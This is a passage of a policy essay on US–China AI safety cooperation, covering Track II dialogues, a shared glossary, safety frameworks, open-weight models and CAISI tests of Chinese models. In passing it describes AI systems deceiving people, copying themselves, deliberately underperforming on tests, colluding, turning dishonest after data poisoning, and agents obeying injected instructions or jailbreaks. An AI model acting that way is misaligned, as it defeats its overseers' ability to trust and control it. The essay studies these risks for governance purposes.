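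The experts had full discretion over the content, so a government could nominate an expert without accepting the findings, and no government can remove findings it dislikes. This independence helps the report survive changes of policy, but it also means that neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government has to act on the findings.

By the time the 2026 edition appeared, the U.S. government had moved away from this agenda. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he was "not here to talk about AI safety," according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States took part at working level in a 2026 international dialogue on AI governance, where its representative emphasized adoption and economic growth.

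### Tracing the effects

The closest match to the red lines is the risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and strategic deception, and the laboratory's researchers tested 18 models against them. Two of the laboratory's scientists had signed the Venice statement, which proposed early-warning thresholds. But the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had suggested yellow warning lines and red lines in July 2024, two months before Venice, so the Venice statement could not have been the original source. The Beijing red lines came four months before his proposal and might have influenced it, as might the frameworks that Western companies had already published.

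The timing also suggests, but doesn't show, that the Shanghai dialogue shaped Chinese companies' voluntary commitments. On 26 July 2025, the day after the dialogue ended, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology led the release of an updated set of commitments, according to Secrss. The number of companies rose from 17 to 22. The update added international cooperation and the prevention of risks from advanced AI, but it didn't define those risks and dropped an earlier reference to agents and robots. Two of the academy's staff had just signed the IDAIS statement, so its staff worked on both texts, but drafting such a document takes longer than a day.

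Official language has also moved closer to that of the scientists. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American research and advocacy group MIRI, quotes a July 2026 statement by Xi Jinping on the need to "forestall loss of control," though the memo collects only encouraging statements. The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) also says that AI should always remain under human control. The dialogues may have contributed to this, since the scientists met senior officials twice, but such concerns could also reach officials in other ways. Zheng Nanning, a Chinese engineer who had signed none of the first four statements, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned publicly that July that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control.

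An effect on American policy is harder to find. The government had little interest in international safety texts after January 2025, and American companies had written thresholds into their own frameworks before the Venice meeting. The Venice signatories presented their proposal as building on those frameworks, so in that case the companies influenced the scientists.

### Signatories who already agree

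One could object that the signatories' agreement is weak evidence of a consensus because the organizers invite people who already believe in extreme risks. The signatory lists give this objection some support. Eight of the 14 members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee had signed at least one IDAIS statement, so the two efforts are not independent evidence. The Safe AI Forum's own staff also sign. The statements are not binding, and even the signatories who run companies have not promised to apply the red lines to their own models.

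Gardels replies by citing the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onward. Those scientists had no power over their governments either, but he credits them with influencing several treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting, and his description of the AI scientists as "disinterested" overlooks the company executives among them. His historical point is still reasonable, because governments that want an agreement need a technical text to start from, and scientists can prepare one before an agreement is politically possible. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was similar, except that both governments had already asked for it.

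The objection is weaker against the Singapore Consensus, whose contributors include engineers and researchers who could change how their companies test models. They did not promise to do so, and the Singapore Consensus says that many recent incidents could have been prevented with existing methods that developers had not adopted. A better sign of influence would be if an American and a Chinese developer used the same test for one of the Beijing red lines, such as an agent copying itself to another machine, and each published the score at which it would halt a release.

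## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and its shared glossary

Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. The participants are mostly specialists in security policy and military technology, and for years they talked mainly about weapons. According to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), they had met 14 times by June 2026. The American and Chinese teams have each published a glossary, and the two glossaries are most useful where they differ.

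### Fourteen rounds

The organizers wanted to learn how each country decides to use AI in its military, and whether experts from both could agree on limits. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the Berggruen Institute and Australia's Minderoo Foundation paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries. Colin Kahl, an under secretary of defense in the Biden administration, recalled at a Brookings (2025) event that the teams met online during the pandemic.

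By April 2024 the teams agreed that weapons using AI should comply with international law, that people should oversee them, and that people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Both militaries could probably accept these principles without changing any weapons. According to Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024), the participants also planned for a working group to simulate typical military uses of AI, look for what might go wrong, and draft rules and crisis procedures.

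The dialogue continued after Trump returned to office. Its twelfth round took place in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025, less than a month after his inauguration and in the same week that Vance, speaking in Paris, dismissed talk of AI safety. Fu Ying and Cecilia Rouse, the president of Brookings, spoke, and nearly 40 people took part, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). More than 40 people attended the fourteenth round in February 2026.

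The next round took place nine months later, in Dubai in November 2025, after the longest gap since at least the start of 2024. The gap may have been due to scheduling, although the two governments were fighting over tariffs for part of that time.

In Dubai, the participants discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). They also worked through two scenarios, one about non-state actors who threaten national security and one about AI systems that behave inconsistently. Three months later in Munich, they discussed the meaning of "loss of control" and ways to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, known as alignment, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round* (2026). By then, the security specialists were discussing many of the same subjects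 as the scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

### Two glossaries side by side

Early on, each side found it could not be sure what the other meant by basic terms. The Chinese team proposed 64 terms for a glossary and the American team 42, and by early 2024 they had worked out joint interpretations of 25. Each team collected its own definitions, often from government documents, and the two teams then compared them instead of trying to write common ones.

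Both teams published their results on 30 August 2024. The Americans relied heavily on Pentagon dictionaries and directives, and the Chinese on military encyclopedias, national standards and diplomatic papers. Kahl called the result a shared glossary, according to China Daily, but it consists of two documents that readers have to compare themselves. Publishing separate definitions was probably the better choice, because vague wording in a common definition can hide a disagreement.

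At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 more terms, all about AI risks, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Americans added nine entries to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) in March 2025. They added a tenth on 20 January 2026, the same day CISS posted its own entry on loss of control.

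The American and Chinese teams define "meaningful human control" of weapons differently. The American team requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions, that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that the weapon has been tested and the operators trained to use it. The Chinese entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) requires a person to give final confirmation at critical points, such as when the weapon selects a target and before it strikes. The Chinese team adds that this is a scholars' concept and not an official military term. The Chinese-language edition uses the term 有目的的人类控制, literally "purposeful human control."

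The U.S. and Chinese governments could both promise meaningful human control and each believe that the other had broken its promise, because the American and Chinese definitions differ. Suppose an officer has two seconds to approve a strike and sees only a red square on a screen. He gives the confirmation that the Chinese definition requires, but lacks the information that the American one requires. A well-informed officer who launches a properly tested weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself could satisfy the American definition, but not the Chinese one, which requires someone to confirm the target before the strike.

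The glossaries disagree less about "controllability" than they seem to. The Americans define it as the ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output. The Chinese define 可控性 (*kěkòngxìng*) as human control at every stage from research to use, so that people can direct, supervise, suspend or terminate a system and remain responsible for it. The American definition doesn't mention shutting a system down, but a separate American entry, "governability," includes the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

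The two sides define "loss of control" (失控, *shīkòng*) differently. For the Americans, it means that people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself. The Chinese definition, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), also covers a system that fails to do what people intended. Read literally, this includes a warehouse robot that stops at the wrong shelf, even if its operator can switch it off at once. The entry also lists extremists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Under the American definition, a model that follows a terrorist's instructions is not out of control, because a person is directing it. A joint pledge to prevent loss of control could therefore cover bioterrorism in Beijing's reading but not in Washington's.

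Li Qiang, the law professor who wrote the Chinese entry, suggests borrowing two tests from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it supports the group and helps plan its military actions. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it ordered that act. By analogy, a company that gave an AI agent a month-long task would have overall control of the agent, but perhaps not effective control of a break-in the agent committed during it. Courts developed these tests to assign responsibility after the event, so the tests would help lawyers more than engineers.

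The teams' definitions do not necessarily match those of AI researchers in their own countries. The Americans define an existential risk as a risk of permanently harming at least 20 percent of the world's population, or of losing half the world's infrastructure or livable environment, even temporarily. Many AI safety researchers reserve the term for human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization.

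### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses the same word, 安全 (*ānquán*), for safety and security, so a translator into English has to choose from context. English speakers usually say "safety" when they mean protection from accidents and unintended harm, and "security" for protection from attackers. In the Chinese version of CISS's June 2026 report, the word appears in both 人工智能安全, which the English version translates as "AI safety," and 国际安全, "international security."

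It is not always easy to choose between "safe" and "secure" when translating 安全. In CISS's English glossary, weapons should be "secure" on one page, and people should use them "safely" on another. The Chinese team also wants AI developers to protect 社会安全, the safety of society, but the English version uses "social security," which most Americans would take to mean pensions.

An American who proposes cooperation on AI safety usually means preventing accidents, misuse or loss of control. In Chinese, the proposal could also cover protecting models from theft or keeping politically unwelcome content out of their answers, which Chinese evaluators also test for. Conversely, an American official who reads "AI security" in a translated proposal may suspect an intelligence operation when the Chinese side only wanted to compare safety tests.

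"Controllable" (可控, *kěkòng*) is ambiguous in a different way, because it doesn't specify who controls what. In the glossary, it means that people control a machine. In Chinese industrial policy, the slogan 自主可控 (*zìzhǔ kěkòng*) describes technology that China can make and maintain without relying on foreigners. A diagnostic system in a Chengdu hospital that its doctors fully control but that runs on American chips would be controllable only in the first sense, since Washington could cut off replacements.

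In the slogan, 自主 means "self-reliant," but the glossary uses it for "autonomous" in "autonomous weapons." A reader who learned Chinese terms only from the glossary might think the slogan described machines that act by themselves under human supervision. The Chinese team defines controllability only as human control, so American readers would not learn the other meaning from its entry.

CISS's sources for its entry on explainability (可解释性) include an international standard that someone probably mistranslated. In the English version, an explanation gives understandable reasons for a decision without arguing that the decision was "necessarily optimal." The Chinese version says something like "without giving reasons for achieving necessary superior characteristics," which makes little sense.

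The two teams agree on the main point, that an explanation should reflect how the system reached its output. They differ more on transparency, which the Chinese team says must not harm national interests. A Chinese laboratory could cite the Chinese team's definition when refusing an inspection, though American companies and agencies also keep secrets.

### Misuse by non-state actors

In 2026 four participants wrote essays on how the two countries could keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from misusing AI. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* begins with three proposals by the American scholar Kyle Chan:

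- Developers in both countries would follow common guidelines on what their models must refuse to do, so that a terrorist could not just turn to the country with the laxer rules.
- The two countries would share information about people who try to misuse AI, such as the prompts they typed and what they seemed to want.
- A hotline would let the governments talk during an attack, in case a third party had disguised it as the work of one of them.

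Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports the measures but doubts they are enough. Computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear arms control easier, and he thinks the major powers would have to stop using advanced technologies against each other. Qi Haotian of Peking University wants to start small, with parallel safety practices and limited technical exchanges. He also opposes broad limits on the spread of AI because they could hold back poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng of CISS argues that two countries cannot solve the problem alone and proposes a wider nonproliferation system. Zheng concedes that nuclear nonproliferation relied on controlling scarce materials, whereas capable models are cheap and widespread.

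Chan's common guidelines are the most practical of these ideas, because each country could apply them without sharing anything sensitive. But they would do little to restrain open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. None of the four authors discusses these models in detail.

Sharing information about suspects would be harder. In 2025, Anthropic reported largely automated cyberattacks and blamed them on a group that it said was sponsored by the Chinese state. Under Chan's proposal, an American company in that position might have to give its evidence to the government it suspected. Qi acknowledges part of this difficulty when he writes that state and non-state activity are not fully separate.

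### Why the dialogue has lasted

The dialogue survived the change of U.S. president in 2025 partly because it was privately funded, so the new administration had no grant to cancel. This does not explain why the Chinese government tolerated the meetings.

R. David Edelman, an American participant, offers another explanation in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He says the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust, because both countries fear that AI could draw them into a conflict neither wants. This is plausible, but the governments had the same interest in their official talks, which lapsed after a single meeting in 2024. Deniability better explains the difference. Officials can adopt or disown ideas from an unofficial dialogue, and they risk very little by letting the experts meet. An official meeting commits them to an agenda, and any failure is public.

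The participants also credit the dialogue's survival to discretion, which may help a dialogue start but does not seem necessary to keep it going. They met quietly in the early years, and a few of the Chinese members still prefer not to be named, but the dialogue has become much more public since 2024 without obvious harm. In mid-2026 Edelman appeared on stage with Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, at a United Nations conference in Geneva. A separate unofficial dialogue on the digital economy, described in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), publishes its members' names and joint recommendations to both governments. It met in October 2024 and again a year later, so it also survived the change of U.S. president.

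The work is also fairly low-risk. The two teams compare definitions, many of them from public documents, and discuss hypothetical crises. They do not build tests together or share code, so the rules on research contact cause them little trouble. The weapons laboratories' exchanges with China in the 1990s were far more vulnerable to suspicion, because an espionage scandal could make any visit to Los Alamos look like a leak. The lack of joint technical work also limits the dialogue, which can clarify what "loss of control" means but does not teach laboratories how to test for it.

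### Independence and influence

A skeptic might say that the Chinese participants can only repeat official positions. Several are retired officers, and two professors at the military's National University of Defense Technology helped write the glossary, which makes it harder to call the dialogue non-official. The Chinese team's entries on weapons reproduce parts of a Chinese government paper. According to that paper, an unacceptable autonomous weapon is lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways people cannot predict. The Chinese team does not mention that a weapon with an off switch would fall outside this description, even if it chose its targets indiscriminately.

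But the two teams set out to compare official definitions, and the Americans also copied the Pentagon's, so the copying is little evidence of what either team can discuss in private. Where no official definition existed, the Chinese participants wrote their own, as Li did for loss of control. Mild criticism also seems possible. A 2026 commentary on Tsinghua CISS's website complains that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed government talks.

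Probably none of the Chinese participants could reject a core policy in public. Even so, an American who wants to know what Beijing might accept will learn more from people close to the government than from a dissident, and those people can also take ideas home. In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment study, Singer and colleagues describe the founding of China's AI safety association as a victory for Chinese policy experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks, and as a case of safety ideas from abroad gaining acceptance in a different political system. Fu Ying has taken part in both the association and the dialogue, but this does not show that the ideas came from the dialogue.

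The doubt about the Americans is harder to answer. Kahl served under Biden, and Edelman and his Brookings colleague Ryan Hass worked in the Obama White House, which may not help them influence the Trump administration. Hass says he has heard skepticism about Track II both while in government and since leaving it. Edelman replies that unofficial dialogues contribute ideas, not access. He argues that officials have no time for 100-hour discussions or 50-page studies, so they rely on outsiders to do that work. This is a good answer if officials want the studies. Former officials may also return to power and use what they have learned, but this is a slow way to influence AI policy because it depends on an election.

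### Links to the government talks

Supporters credit the dialogue with some influence on both governments. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* claims it helped lay the groundwork for the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* counts agreement on human control over nuclear decisions among the dialogue's achievements.

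The dates fit the nuclear claim, since Brookings reported the two teams' agreement in April 2024, seven months before Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima. But the U.S. government had already adopted the principle in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so it did not need the dialogue for the idea. The talks may have shown American officials that Beijing would accept it. Establishing that would require an official's recollection or a briefing note, and the participants' accounts cite neither.

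The claim about Geneva looks weaker. Hass calls that meeting "shambolic" because the two governments arrived expecting different agendas. After nine rounds, the unofficial participants presumably knew fairly well what each side wanted to discuss. Either the officials who prepared the meeting did not receive this information, or they did not use it.

The governments' influence on the dialogue is easier to document. In Dubai, the participants started their discussion of AI and nuclear weapons from the Lima statement. Sun Chenghao of CISS has since proposed extending the principle of human control to other strategic weapons, and suggests that Track II dialogues could first work out which ones. If the two teams published such a list and the governments later adopted it, outsiders could compare the texts and trace the dialogue's influence much more easily than they can for Lima.

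## Open publication of models, tests and safety frameworks

Researchers can also learn from each other without meeting. An engineer in Shanghai can read an American safety paper the day it appears, and an American can download a Chinese open-weight model and study it on her own machines. Neither needs a visa or an invitation, and American export controls mostly do not cover published work. Because papers cite their sources, tracing a method from one country to the other is often easier than finding out what a private dialogue achieved.

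### Explaining a model to users and to researchers

Regulators who ask for explainability usually want disclosure to users. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people ask for an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them, and American lenders must tell rejected credit applicants why they were turned down. A company can satisfy such a rule with a few plain sentences, even if nobody has checked that they match what happened inside the model.

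Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. To find out why a hiring model's advice changes with the applicant's name, a researcher could record the numbers inside the model as it reads the same application under different names, and look for a pattern that appears with only some of the names. If altering the pattern changes the advice, she has found part of the cause. She needs the model's parameters to do this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, notes that an online service that only returns answers does not give researchers enough access for some interpretability work.

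Foreign researchers' opportunities therefore depend on which models developers publish, and American researchers currently have more to study. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), the Shanghai AI Laboratory's test report of February 2026, covers eight Chinese models and five American ones. Six of the Chinese models were open-weight, but the only open-weight American model was Google's Gemma 3, the smallest open model in the set. With closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the laboratory's staff could only send questions and study the answers.

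In November 2025 the American testing center, then called CAISI, examined Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party talking points in the test when the staff questioned it in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

The test shows that the language of a question affects the answer, but it doesn't show why. Moonshot might have trained the model to follow the official line in Chinese, or the model might have learned it from Chinese web pages that repeat it. Interpretability researchers in any country could look for signs of either explanation, because the model's parameters are public.

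Open weights also let researchers retrain a model and see what changes. Liu and colleagues report that when only 1 to 5 percent of the training examples were bad, models became dishonest about unrelated subjects too. Reducing the share of bad examples improved honesty only slightly. This result is useful to any developer in either country that buys training data from contractors. An American laboratory could repeat the experiment on its own model.

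Some researchers cannot afford to study the largest open models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and 聯合新聞網's *日、美合作AI實力調查 中國Kimi K3排名第6* puts the cost of the equipment needed to run it at millions to tens of millions of yen, or up to several hundred thousand dollars. A university group may have to study a smaller model instead, and its findings may not hold for the larger one.

### Where the Shanghai framework came from

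By November 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had safety frameworks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published theirs in July 2025 and a second version a year later.

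The laboratory's staff had read the American frameworks. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which set out the laboratory's general approach, presents its yellow line, an early-warning threshold, as an extension of policies such as Anthropic's. This explicit reference is better evidence of influence than any of the joint statements. The dialogues may also have contributed, since the same passage asks for only basic testing below the line and stricter checks above it, much as the Venice statement had three months earlier.

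The test reports draw on outside work just as openly. Liu and colleagues cite Google for the distinction between an AI system that helps a human attacker and one that attacks by itself. They tested again partly because METR, an American research nonprofit, had estimated that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. They also used Cybench, a published set of hacking exercises, and found that models solved the easy and moderate ones but failed those that required long planning. CAISI ran Cybench on Kimi K2 Thinking too. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai and an American government agency thus used the same test without needing each other's help, though they may have set it up differently.

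Most of this borrowing went from the United States to China. It is harder to find an American developer that has adopted a Chinese safety method.

### The Shanghai framework beside OpenAI's

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three dangers, according to a summary by the software vendor Future AGI: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A second list, of dangers OpenAI is still researching, includes models that copy themselves, models that deliberately do badly on tests, nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, and the undermining of safeguards. The Shanghai laboratory's first report covered all of these subjects, except that it had no separate headings for the last three. It also covered persuasion, as well as collusion, in which several AI agents work together to cheat people.

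The frameworks differ most clearly on persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that most of the models were good at persuading people, which put them in the yellow zone. No model crossed a red line in any area, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Persuasion is on neither of OpenAI's lists, so the same result would have had no consequence under its framework. In 2026 the Chinese laboratory described a training method that made models harder to sway, reducing their changes of opinion by up to 62 percent.

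Both frameworks have two thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that a model near a yellow line needs more protection and oversight before work continues, and that crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability and during development of one with "Critical" capability. Crossing a red line is therefore a reason to stop, whereas OpenAI could keep developing a Critical model if it judged its safeguards sufficient.

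The Shanghai framework lists public tests for some of its red lines. One biological red line, for example, concerns making harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. Its tests include WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two published sets of biology questions. OpenAI combines automated tests with slower work by human experts. Outsiders can repeat the public tests more easily than the expert work, but a developer can also train on those tests, by accident or on purpose, which would make its scores unreliable.

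Few frameworks set exact limits on test scores. xAI's did when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reviewed it. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Both limits are clear, but the second is not strict, because a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would pass. A company that promises only to use expert judgment might hold its models to a higher standard, but outsiders could not tell whether it did.

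A bigger weakness of the Shanghai framework is that nobody has to follow it. The laboratory tests other developers' models and offers them its framework as an example. If the laboratory puts a ByteDance model in the yellow zone, ByteDance doesn't have to do anything. OpenAI's framework at least governs OpenAI itself, though the company can change it.

A Chinese developer that wanted to copy American practice would also have to choose which American developer to follow. Bengio and colleagues found that most frameworks cover similar dangers but differ in how often the developer tests, how much margin it leaves below a threshold, and whether it would delete a model's weights or only pause development. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* works backward from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. The Shanghai framework is similar to the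 American ones.

### Rules for models that nobody can recall

Most frameworks assume that the developer still controls its model after release and can watch for misuse, close accounts, or withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues go through the Shanghai framework stage by stage and find that often very little remains of a protection once the weights are public. A developer can publish a corrected version of a flawed model, but it can't make anyone install it.

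They therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by the most dangerous thing a well-funded user could turn it into, and setting a lower threshold for concern than for a closed model of the same ability. They also advise developers to ask how much the model adds to what people can already get elsewhere, since a model that only matches existing ones adds little risk. They write that leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives the longest-lasting protection, because a user cannot bring back knowledge the model never learned, but even this protection fails if the user supplies the missing information.

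Under the framework, a developer can release a green-zone model in full, should release a yellow-zone model in stages or only to approved users, and should withhold a red-zone model. The framework sets no numerical boundaries between the zones. A developer instead weighs who might misuse the model, where people will run it, what it can do, and how well society could cope with the harm. Two honest companies could therefore put the same model in different zones, so the framework works better as guidance for careful developers than as a check on carelessness.

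The framework omits loss of control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That reasoning is questionable, since an agent can copy itself more easily if its parameters are already online.

Still, Z.ai appears to have followed some of this advice. When it launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it cited the risk of misuse and first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes partly from Z.ai itself and doesn't include the partners' findings. But outsiders can observe a delay in publishing weights, which makes it stronger evidence than a signature on a statement.

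The reason for the delay is unclear. In April the London signatories of the International Dialogues had asked for this kind of caution with open-weight models. The American company Thinking Machines Lab published a proposal for safe release on 31 July, and the framework cites it. Concordia AI also held workshops on the subject in Paris and, with FAR.AI, in Shanghai. Z.ai's staff could have learned from any of these, or simply worried about what their model could do.

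### What Chinese companies have promised

The voluntary commitments led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology are less demanding than either framework. The July 2025 version asks companies to "strengthen the assessment of risks" from the abuse of AI in frontier fields. It does not set a threshold or say what a company should do after a bad result.

IT之家 reported, in an article carried by 網易, that the academy planned to follow up with disclosure and testing. There is little public evidence of what this produced. The commitments were mild, but AI Frontiers pointed out that DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, was missing from the second round.

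Signatories to the 2024 Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks, but no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments by 2025. Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu AI, has since come closer by helping to write the open-weight framework. However, that document offers advice to the whole industry and does not specify which test result would stop Z.ai from releasing its next model.

### American tests of Chinese models

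President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results. On 30 September 2025 the center reported on three DeepSeek models, which it had compared with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

- The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
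- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.
- When testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8 percent.

Later models did better. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40 percent of the Cybench exercises, against 73.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5, but slightly beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. In April 2026 the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July the center and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint study of Kimi K3's cyber abilities. One of their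 tests gives a model a software flaw and measures whether it can build a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

### Whether the tests are fair

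DeepSeek's own report on V4 made the model look roughly equal to its American rivals. The center got a different result partly because it used different tests, including some whose questions are not public. Either side could be accused of choosing tests that suit it. NIST answers that the center chose its tests before it saw the results, which is a good defense. Keeping questions private prevents models from being trained on them, but it also means that DeepSeek can't rerun those tests and has to trust an agency of a rival government.

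The 94 percent figure may also partly reflect a difference in filters. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 are closed models, which their owners can surround with filters, whereas anyone can run DeepSeek's weights without any. The testers may therefore have compared bare weights with a filtered service. The American group also included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which weakens this objection, but NIST's summary gives only a single figure for the American models. A bank choosing a chatbot may not care where the protection comes from, but the source matters to a researcher who wants to know whether DeepSeek's safety training works.

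Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the DeepSeek study an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A Chinese engineer who agreed with the finding on hijacked agents might find it awkward to say so after that. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on evaluation methods, but she wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US," according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

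The technical results seem mostly sound. The center has published findings that don't suit Lutnick's argument, such as Kimi K2 Thinking's mathematics score and the fact that V4 cost less to use than other models of similar ability. Independent testers have also found weak safeguards. In a ranking by a Nikkei publication and the American company Weights & Biases, Kimi K3 came sixth overall, ahead of Google's models, but only 33rd for ethics and 70th for controlling inappropriate content.

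CAISI counts agreement with the Chinese government's talking points as a fault, while Chinese evaluators check for output that the government dislikes. The same answer could therefore pass one country's test and fail the other's, and better methods will not settle this argument about censorship. Cyber tests have no such inherent conflict, since neither government wants a foreign criminal to have a capable hacking tool.

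The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report co-led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, calls for evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence." The American reports include many comparisons, but a reviewer in Beijing cannot see all of the tests. The Shanghai laboratory is open about its methods and has tested American models, so it could provide a second assessment of some of the same abilities.

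More accurate tests might not change many minds in Washington. Zilan Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind for a year, yet people there keep saying that China is catching up or might win. She attributes these claims more to anxiety than to evidence.

### Training on a rival's answers

American officials and companies also suspect that some of China's progress comes from distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model to give similar answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

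On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The agencies may have strong evidence, but the charge would be hard for outsiders to check. The best proof would be the American companies' records of who asked their models what. Similarities between Chinese and American models' answers are weaker evidence, because a Chinese model could have learned from the large amount of American model output now on the web.

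Companies differ on distillation. Moonshot lets others distill Kimi K3, which makes sense since it already gives away its weights. An American company that sells access to a closed model has more to lose from distillation.

Measures against distillation could also hurt safety research. To test GPT-5.2, the Shanghai laboratory had to send it many automated questions and save the answers, which could look to OpenAI much like an attempt to copy the model. A company might block testing and copying alike, or hide the reasoning that its model writes before answering, because a competitor could train on it. Researchers use that reasoning to study how a model reached its answer. Tse and colleagues ask developers to disclose at least whether a model reasons at length before answering and whether anyone monitors the full reasoning or only the final output. Disclosing this would not give a competitor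 anything to train on.

### Reasons to publish less

Chinese experts have become more worried about misuse of open-weight models. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found this growing concern in a Chinese roadmap for AI standards. Cai, however, warns against treating open-source models as a security matter by default. Both positions are reasonable, because a release that helps a criminal also lets a hospital run a model without sending patient records abroad.

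The pressure to hold models back will probably grow as they improve. By Tse and colleagues' reasoning, an open model well below the best closed ones needs only light checks, while one that surpasses them needs the most intensive testing before release. Chinese developers have been able to publish freely in part because they were behind. If they caught up, following their own safety guidance would mean slowing down.

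Commercial interest also favors keeping models closed. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its flagship when the Shanghai laboratory ran its 2026 tests, and ByteDance withheld those of a recent Doubao model. American companies already keep their strongest models closed and withhold much of what they know about testing them.

A Chinese turn toward closed models would hinder American researchers more than Chinese ones, who already have few American model weights to study. It would especially hinder the American testing center, because its testing agreements are all with American companies.

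## Which safety practices could be shared

If developers in both countries publish less, researchers will depend more on what the two sides agree to share. Officials who approve such sharing need a way to tell harmless exchanges from harmful ones, and lists of restricted institutions do not give them one.

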